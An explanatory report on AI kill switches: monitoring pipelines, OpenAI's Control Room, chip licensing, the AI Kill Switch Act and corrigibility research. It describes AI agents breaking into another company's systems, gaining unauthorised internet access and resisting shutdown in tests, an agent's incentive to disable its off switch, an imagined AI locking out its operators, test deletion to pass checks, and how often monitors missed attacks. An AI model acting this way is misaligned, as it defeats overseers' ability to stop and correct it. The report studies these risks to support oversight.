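Training data is also likely to miss rare events. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise self-driving taxi. The taxi stopped, then dragged her several yards as it tried to pull over. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this case. The case is also a problem for people who favour guards, because pulling over after a collision is usually a sensible way to reach a safe state.

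Testing alone can't show whether a machine-learned driving system is safe enough. Americans have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles driven, so showing that a self-driving car is ten times safer would take about a billion miles of driving without a death. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that AI systems are safe, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this speculative. They accept that a car in ordinary traffic needs both good guards and good learned perception. The case for relying mainly on a guard is much stronger when ordinary instruments can measure the danger, as with an aircraft's distance from a boundary.

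Designers can sometimes make a simple guard sufficient by changing the controller's job. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track instead of a public road. The bus would no longer have to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, so a simple guard could be enough, but the bus could take passengers only where there was a track.

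## Stopping an AI service from outside

Most people use large AI models over the internet. The models run on specialised chips in data centres, which receive each request and send back text or computer code. A company that wants to stop such a model doesn't have to brake or land anything, but it does need everything the steam vessel needed: a way to detect danger, a rule for when to trip, a means of carrying out the trip (probably the easiest part), and a state in which nobody comes to harm afterwards.

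### Refusing requests

An AI *agent* is a program that gives a model a task and carries out the action in the model's reply, such as running code or sending an email. It then asks the model for the next action, and may repeat this loop hundreds of times. If the model stops replying, the agent has no next action to carry out.

A company can therefore stop an agent by refusing its requests to the model. It can also revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to email, files or a bank account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce, a business software company, that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account, and then blocks the credentials. Salesforce says the stop holds even if the agent tries to get around it, but this is a seller's claim. As a last resort, a company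 can cut power to the chips that run the model. This method depends least on software, but it stops every other job on those chips.

None of these steps undoes what the agent has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, much as inserting a reactor's rods doesn't stop its fuel from producing heat. The article also cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut agents off from their models, as well as stop the agents' own programs.

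OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has built a central system for stopping its own research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, the software that runs the model sends the job's identifying code to Control Room before answering a request, and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from *caching*, which presumably means the software can reuse a recent permission for a short time instead of checking again.

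Control Room also fails safe, like a contactor that needs current to stay closed. If it stops working, no model answers any request until it is running again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. When OpenAI announced the system in November 2026, this applied to research on its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

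The rule refuses any request whose job is on the stopped list, and it seems simple enough to check completely. It is much harder to show that every copy of every model checks for permission. A second heater wired around the steam vessel's contactor would stay on after a trip, and a model running outside Control Room would likewise keep answering. OpenAI says it continually checks for such models. The 35-second limit is also the company's own figure.

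A false stop in a research system delays some researchers by a few hours, but a similar fault in a customer-facing service could cut off every customer at once. It is therefore harder to decide whether to make that service fail-safe. HeadTopics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds* reports that OpenAI considers its customer-facing service more centralised than its research systems and already has tools for shutting models down quickly.

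### Using one model to watch another

The vessel's trip compares the pressure with 10 bar. Some dangers from an AI agent are nearly as easy to measure, such as spending more than a fixed budget or connecting to a computer that isn't on an approved list. Others depend on context. An agent that searches a network for weak points may be doing a security test that the network's owner requested, or it may be starting an attack. It's hard to write a simple rule that separates the two cases, so AI companies use another model to monitor the agent's activity. Because this guard relies on machine learning, the service is an unassuredly guarded system in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms.

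OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every *token* (a word or part of a word) it produces. If they find something suspicious, they refer it to larger, more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it covers.

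Using stages saves money because the expensive investigators examine only a small part of the activity. But the system catches a danger only if both stages recognise it, as in two-out-of-two voting. If the detectors flag 90 per cent of dangerous cases and the investigators recognise 90 per cent of those, the system catches only 81 per cent.

False alarms are the reason for accepting this. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, of which one is dangerous. Its monitor catches half of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000. Staff would get about 100 false alarms a day and one real alarm every two days. With only about one alarm in 200 being real, staff might start to ignore them, as pilots did with ground-collision warnings. A second stage that removed 99 per cent of the false alarms would leave about one false alarm a day.

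Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Axios reports that the monitor never caught half of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. It therefore caught the other 12 sometimes, which means that it must have caught between 23 and 47 per cent of attacks in a single trial, on average. If its misses had been independent from one trial to the next, at most about 7 per cent of the attacks would have gone uncaught in all ten trials, rather than 50 per cent. Running the same monitor again therefore adds less protection than an independent check would, a bit like adding a second pressure gauge to a blocked pipe.

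The testers designed these attacks specially, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch. The results come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, the results suggest a probability of failure on demand of more than one half, whereas HSE expects a person responding to an alarm to fail about one time in ten. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

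### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI then changed how it responds to alarms. Under the procedure it published in August, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

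This is the right burden of proof for a protection system. The teams can stop the agent if they can't show that it's safe, even if they haven't shown that it's dangerous. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, a computer similarly refuses access unless a rule allows it.

The pause itself is not fail-safe, however, because a person has to start it. If nobody answers the page, the activity presumably continues. A stricter version would pause the activity automatically after 30 minutes unless someone had cleared it. The procedure is also slower than a reactor trip. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning, so the alert, the decision and Control Room's delay could together take just over an hour.

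In August, this protection covered only some of OpenAI's activity. The company required monitoring for training and testing that involved tools, on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For Astra, a more advanced model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

OpenAI's goal, as quoted by Axios, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not have to wait for a person. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress that engineers were working on this. By November, according to The Insider, a monitor could send Control Room a command to stop a job. OpenAI also has a monitor that can automatically stop some customers' conversations with its models. In its instructions for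 developers, OpenAI warns that this monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and it advises customers to keep human approval for important actions.

Some evidence suggests that the monitoring works. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, and that a monitor detected another incident in September, when a model in training gained unauthorised access to the internet. The September detection is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew about the July break-in and could have adjusted its system to catch it. But neither case shows how many incidents the monitoring has missed.

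### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government caused a much larger shutdown in June 2026. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order using its powers over exports, and that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that evening. Anthropic had no way to apply a rule about nationality at the time, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*.

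Neither model had misbehaved. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way for users to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed only a few minor, known software flaws. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Willison (2026) quotes the company's announcement that it would begin restoring access the next day.

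The trip worked quickly, as Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers within a few hours, but it also cut off many people the order didn't name. If Anthropic was right about the danger, the trip was spurious. Even if the government was right, American users lost access for nearly three weeks only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

Cutting off only some users requires information that the company collects before the emergency. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks would make the stop more complicated than refusing everyone, because each would require accurate records and some way to handle a user who gave false details.

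The suspension was also an easy test of the action, because Anthropic didn't have to find a particular agent or stop one that was trying to keep running.

### What users are left with

Switching the model off leaves the data centre in a safe state, but the people who were relying on the model may not be safe. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. Each organisation's plan has to depend on what it uses the model for.

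A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes can go back to reading the notes, as long as they are stored somewhere else. If it uses the model to decide which emergency calls to answer first, it needs trained people who can take over within seconds. A delivery vehicle that asks a remote model how to get around an obstacle should be able to brake and park by itself. It needs this ability even if no government ever orders the model shut down, because it can lose its connection in a tunnel.

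Stopping an agent immediately may leave a business with half-finished work. If the agent is moving customer records from one database to another, some records could end up in both and others in neither. A controlled stop, like the category 1 stop for machinery, would let ordinary software finish or undo the current step before cutting off the agent. The delay should be short and fixed, because the agent might be doing harm in the meantime. For a severe alarm, it is probably better to stop immediately and repair the records later.

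Another option is to fall back to a weaker model. Fortune reports that Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available during the June suspension, so many customers could presumably have moved their work to it. This resembles Sha's Simplex architecture, except that engineers have verified Sha's backup controller. Nobody has verified an older language model in that sense, and although it may be less able to do harm, it can still be wrong.

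A fallback also has to avoid the fault that caused the trip. If someone has found a jailbreak that works on both the current model and an older one, switching to the older one achieves little. If an operator has cut power to a data centre, the fallback can't run there either. For some tasks, a fixed set of rules or a person with a telephone would be a better substitute.

An organisation that has never used its fallback can't know that it works. An old password or a missing file could be a dormant failure. The organisation could find such problems by switching to its fallback for an hour every few months, as a plant tests its trips, and could choose a quiet hour for the first attempt.

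### Chips that need a licence

Control Room works because OpenAI runs the computers. It can't stop a model on chips that somebody else owns or has stolen. Several researchers have therefore proposed building the switch into the chip, so that the chip works only while it has a valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this *offline licensing*.

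*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes an early version. Each advanced chip would have a security module that periodically needed a new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If none arrived, the module would disable the chip. Either could withhold a licence if, for example, it found that the owner had smuggled the chip abroad.

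A chip that needs regular permission to run has a dead man's switch, because it stops when permission doesn't arrive. This has an important advantage over an off signal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip in an unknown location with no internet connection.

Suppose a licence lasts 24 hours, and each chip gets a new one just as the old one expires. If the authority stops issuing licences, a chip that has just renewed can run for another 24 hours, and the average chip will run for 12. If the licensing system breaks down, everyone's chips stop in the same way, a quarter of them within 6 hours and all of them within 24.

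The authority can make breakdowns less disruptive by replacing each licence long before it expires.

| Licence lasts | Chip gets a new one | Longest run after the authority withdraws permission | Breakdown begins to stop chips after | Breakdown stops all chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Every 24 hours | 24 hours | No time at all | 24 hours |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 24 hours | 23 hours | 24 hours |
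| 30 days | Every day | 30 days | 29 days | 30 days |

Hourly renewal gives engineers 23 hours to fix a breakdown, and no chip runs for more than 24 hours after a deliberate withdrawal. But the average chip then runs for about 23.5 hours instead of 12, because every chip has a nearly new licence. A longer licence allows more time for repairs but also lets a dangerous model run for longer. No choice of licence length or renewal interval can remove this trade-off, because a chip can't distinguish a refused licence from a lost connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. That would work better against smuggled chips than against an agent already attacking a hospital's computers.

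### How Petrie's switch would work

Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block would control a minor but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data. To get permission, a block would generate a random number and send it to the authority. The authority would sign a licence for that number with a secret key, and the block would check the signature. Each licence would match only one random number, so nobody could use it twice.

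A valid licence adds to an allowance stored in the block. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Since the block counts operations rather than hours, a licence for 24 hours of work at full speed would last 48 hours on a chip running at half speed. The delay in the example could therefore be longer than 24 hours.

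Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the parts they control. Petrie's switch therefore has very strong protection against failing to stop.

The drawback is a higher risk of stopping by mistake. If one block in a million wrongly refused to work, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain at least one such block, and their calculations could come out wrong. Petrie recognises that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects chipmakers' methods for other components to keep the risk down. A design mistake would be more serious, because it would be in every block. He suggests using several different designs on each chip and formally verifying them, which seems feasible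 for circuits this small.

Petrie's proposal is so far only a design, with no reported prototype or test. The chips would take years to develop and even longer to replace older ones. CNAS's proposal is closer to existing technology. Some companies already use licences of this kind on commercial hardware, and Apple, Nvidia and others sell chips with many of the necessary security features. But CNAS says commercial versions generally aren't built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection, and called for substantial testing before anyone relied on it against a determined opponent.

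Formal verification could show that a block stops when its allowance reaches zero, but not that every important path through the chip goes through a block, that the factory built the chip as designed, or that the authority has kept its key secret. Petrie recommends audits of the layout, inspection of sample chips and secure storage for the keys. These measures are probably harder to do well than verifying the block.

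### Many sites and copied models

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detection among the reasons that a simple off switch may not be enough. A large service may run in many data centres, so it can't be stopped by cutting the power at one of them. This objection is fairly weak when one company controls all the data centres, as Anthropic showed in June, but much stronger when the company running the service doesn't control them all.

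A model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, are files that somebody can copy. Once a company publishes them, or a thief takes them, refusing requests in the company's own data centres has no effect on the copies. A chip licence controls the hardware rather than the model, so it would affect every copy running on chips that require a licence, but not copies on older chips. Petrie's goal is also to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, not to stop someone who has only a few. This kind of switch couldn't stop a capable model that ran on a single computer.

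In 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued that countries should build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, which they called an "off switch". Governments would first need to know where the advanced chips are. CNAS thinks international co-operation of this kind is more practical than it sounds, because only a few allied countries control the supply chain for the best chips. Those countries could put licences into new chips without everyone's agreement, but they would still need inspections to check whether buyers had tampered with the chips.

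The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that AI scientists drew up after a conference in April 2025, includes ways to monitor AI systems after release and intervene when something goes wrong. Treating these as open research problems is a reasonable reply both to people who think an off switch can't work and to people who think it would be easy. A trial of an international switch on a small group of licensed chips in several countries would provide much better evidence than an agreement on paper.

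### Who can use the switch

A government could use a switch that stops most of the world's AI chips to damage another country's economy, and a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups of the key in different places and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence.

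The number of approvals matters for the same reason that it matters with pressure sensors. Suppose five governments each hold a key.

| Approvals needed to renew a licence | Governments that must refuse to stop the chips | Keys a thief needs to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| One | Five | One |
| Three | Three | Three |
| Five | One | Five |

If all five governments have to approve, any one of them can stop every chip, possibly by accident if its computer breaks. If one approval is enough, a single government can keep the chips running against the wishes of the other four. Requiring three is a compromise, but three governments could still act together against the other two.

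Users who depend on the chips would want a way to stop only the dangerous work. Petrie thinks later versions might issue licences for particular models or jobs, so that a hospital could keep its service while an attacker lost theirs. The chip would then have to recognise which model it was running, which is a much larger task than counting down to zero and harder to verify.

Technical safeguards can't determine when a stop is justified. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is still unclear who would use a switch, what it would shut off and in what circumstances. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe AI releases through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts, but said that the order it received didn't meet that standard. The letter gave no details of the security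 concern, so the company had to disable both models before it could find out what the alleged danger was.

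## Laws that require AI systems to have a shutdown capability

When the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, no federal law required Anthropic to be able to switch its models off. Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026, H.R. 9917). It would require the largest AI companies to maintain the means to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The European Union has a stop-button rule that doesn't apply yet, and California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. All three texts state what a mechanism must do, so an engineer can read them much like the specification for the steam vessel's trip.

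### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

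The revenue test fits AI models badly because companies replace them often. If a company starts selling a new model in March 2027, then on a literal reading the bill wouldn't cover it until 2028, because the model earned nothing in 2026. By 2028, the company might already have withdrawn it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would probably treat successive models as one technology. It could also settle the question when it updates both definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

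A covered company would need the ability to:

- stop *inference*, which means running the model to answer requests
- end users' access to the model
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky
- shut the model down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it's unclear what the last item adds to the first. A model that isn't responding to any users might still be in training, or loaded on its chips and ready to start again.

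DHS must also consider requiring milder measures when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow the model, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the ability to slow a model as a requirement for companies, but the bill's text only requires DHS to consider it.

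### When the government could act

DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other kinds require no harm and include interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding something from a monitoring system, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

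An AI system that hides its actions from a monitor is a warning sign, like pressure above 10 bar in a vessel that can withstand 15, so DHS could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. But the trigger still seems too late for some dangers, because a credible risk of an incident would not be enough for an order. It also seems too sensitive in other cases, because the definition of loss of control is very broad. For example, a programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Read literally, the bill would make the company report that to DHS within 15 days, and a large service might produce many such cases a day.

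The bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from reporting. *Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws, and without the exemption companies would have to report failures they had provoked on purpose. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's systems, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

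Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the break-in and the suspension of Fable 5. The text probably covers neither. In the Fable 5 case, the reported worry was a jailbreak, and nobody has publicly claimed that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

The sponsors' copy of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. The date also weakens the criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

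A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would check compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if DHS did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while DHS reconsidered it, like a trip that holds until a person resets it. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when DHS should lift it.

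The penalty for breaking the law would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns $500 million a year from its models takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is less than either maximum fine. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the larger maximum is about 15 per cent of a day's revenue.

### Stop buttons in Europe and California

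Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

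Article 14 applies based on a system's use, while the US bill applies based on a model's cost and revenue. An employer that uses the stop button under the European law shuts down its own hiring software, but an order under the US bill could cut off every customer of a model.

California's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training, the model, and every modified version that the developer controlled, which settled the question that H.R. 9917 leaves open. The definition did not include copies controlled by other people. Developers had to write down when they would use the shutdown and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they were complying.

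Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Two years later he ordered a panel of experts to study a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). Gulf News reports that the panel's recommendations are to include independent checks of whether emergency shutoffs work.

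### Reading the laws as specifications

An engineer writing a specification for a shutdown mechanism would want to answer at least these five questions:

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 14 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable must it be? | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| How quickly must it act? | No figure | No figure | "Promptly" |
| Must it be independent of the system it stops? | No | No | No |
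| Must anyone test it regularly? | No | No | Yearly audit, but no specified test |
| What is the safe state? | Not stated | Required, but not defined | Not stated |

A reliability target would be fairly easy to add. A company that made 459 unannounced stops in a row without a failure would show with 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 1 in 100. It could do this in a year with a little more than one test a day, each on a single account or research job. These tests would show less about stopping the whole service, which the company could try only rarely.

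H.R. 9917 sets no deadline for stopping an AI system, although an order could set one. The bill uses the phrase "as soon as practicable" for saving records, notifying users and confirming compliance. OpenAI says it can stop a research job within 35 seconds. The June order reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

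The bill treats an AI system's interference with a shutdown as an incident, but doesn't require companies to prevent the system from accessing the shutdown mechanism. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its operators. A switch that depended on those passwords could satisfy the bill and still be useless against that AI. DHS could prevent this with a rule that denies the model access to the shutdown system's code and credentials.

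The lack of regular testing is probably the most serious gap. The bill requires DHS to audit the mechanism only after an emergency order. It also excuses any technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages companies to fix the defects they find, but a company that never tests its switch won't find any. Suppose a switch has been broken for three years and fails during an emergency. On a literal reading, the company would owe no penalty if it repaired the switch within 30 days. One sentence requiring a yearly test would mostly solve this.

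The bill comes closest to describing a safe state where it refers to transferring services to a backup. It doesn't settle whether a company may let an AI agent finish a payment before stopping it. Machinery engineers make a similar choice when they choose between categories of stop.

A law can set design principles without specifying every number. The NRC's design criteria leave most figures for reactor protection to other documents, but they require tolerance of single failures, an acceptable state after a failure, and testing during operation. Congress could write similar principles in a page. H.R. 9917 instead leaves the technical content to DHS, in mandatory rules due 90 days after enactment and voluntary standards due at 180 days. Companies might have to comply with the first rules three months before DHS published its advice on how to shut a model down. DHS could copy the standards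 into the rules when it updated the rules a year later.

### Who may order a shutdown

The Commerce Department based its June order on export controls. The Atlantic Council argues that these suit the case poorly because they normally target particular uses of a technology, such as developing a weapon. It wants Congress to create a clear, public process. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, objects that there was no published threshold, no independent review and no way to contest the order's scope. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. A White House official told Politico anonymously that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to co-operate.

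The law is no clearer in Britain, where Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* calls governments' grounds for ordering a shutdown "muddled and fragmented". British export controls could cover AI, but they are mainly meant to keep risky technology from leaving the country.

H.R. 9917 would improve on the June procedure by naming the official who decides, listing the grounds, and requiring a report to Congress. But the Secretary would not need the agreement of the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, only to consult them, and a company's first appeal would go to the Secretary who made the decision. The bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress. It also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again when no covered incident had occurred.

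Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that DHS would have no switch of its own and no direct access to companies' servers. The German broadcaster DW objects that the law would therefore depend on private companies' co-operation. If a company refused, DHS could only fine it or go to court, which would take much longer than a cyberattack. Even so, leaving the switch with the company is probably safer, because anyone who broke into a government switch could turn off every major model. Reason reports that similar worries about a single point of failure helped end a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch".

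A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would let companies make even the decision to stop a model. This would protect them from a government that abused its power, but they would have a financial reason not to stop a model. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exempt most such software, though a prescription tool that relied on a covered model could still stop working if that model were shut down.

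### Arguments over a legal duty

Lieu's office argues that developers have no legal duty to keep a working way to intervene, even though their systems increasingly act on their own. It cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares a shutdown switch to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster. He expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets.

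Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Reason that the government was more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an attack. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. That concern is reasonable for this bill, because a company could meet the minimum with an untested switch. It would apply less to a law that required regular tests.

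Critics also worry that a shutdown could harm people who rely on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told McEachran that a switch could cause economic harm if someone used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Under the bill, DHS must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the Secretary isn't explicitly required to weigh this before issuing an order, only to keep the order proportionate to the incident.

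Bill Gates would rather have mandatory monitoring than a shutdown requirement. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him saying that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He is probably right that monitoring needs more attention, since a switch is useless if nobody knows when to use it. But people's current ability to stop these systems is a poor argument against a law to preserve that ability, just as a steam vessel that has never overheated still needs a safety trip.

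The bill's two main parts don't depend on each other. Congress could require companies to maintain and test a shutdown mechanism without deciding who in government may order its use. The case for requiring the mechanism seems stronger, because many of the objections concern the government's power to order a shutdown.

### Where the bill stands

In late November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session between the November elections and the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by 3 January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

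The annual defence bill often carries smaller measures into law. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act was not one of them.

The bill may do better in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Moran will co-chair a new bipartisan group on AI safety in the House. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that both parties are interested in kill switches, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

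President Trump would have to sign the bill, unless Congress overrode his veto. In April, when an interviewer asked whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, he said "there should be," according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). By September he had rejected guardrails on AI, Axios reported, and before the elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won.

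## Giving an AI system the goal of accepting or seeking shutdown

Unlike the steam in the vessel, an AI agent may have a reason to interfere with its shutdown mechanism. It chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, and it usually can't achieve the goal once somebody has switched it off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot sent for coffee therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

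The argument applies to almost any goal, but only if the system plans ahead, has information about the switch and can do something about it. Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) gives an older and milder example. Programs rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations in video games learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the familiar start of the game.

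A company can try to make an AI system's off switch harder to disable. Several researchers have instead looked for a goal that would give the system no reason to disable it.

### Compensation for being switched off

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked what goal would make an agent behave well around a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its task until someone presses the button, then shut down. It should neither prevent a press nor cause one, and any new agents it builds should also obey the button.

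Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 100 points and shutting down at 0, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 50 points. If it spends 10 points' worth of effort on jamming the button, it can expect 90, so it jams the button. If shutting down is instead worth 150 points, the agent prefers to be shut down, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might do something alarming to make people press it.

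If shutdown is worth exactly 100 points, the agent can expect 100 either way, and any effort to influence the press is wasted. *Utility indifference*, a method that Armstrong set out in a 2010 paper of the same name, keeps the two values equal by adding compensation when someone presses the button:

compensation = value the agent expects if nobody presses the button − value it expects from shutting down

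The compensation has to change whenever the agent's prospects do. If it stayed fixed, an agent that had just won a lottery would have more to lose from a press of the shutdown button.

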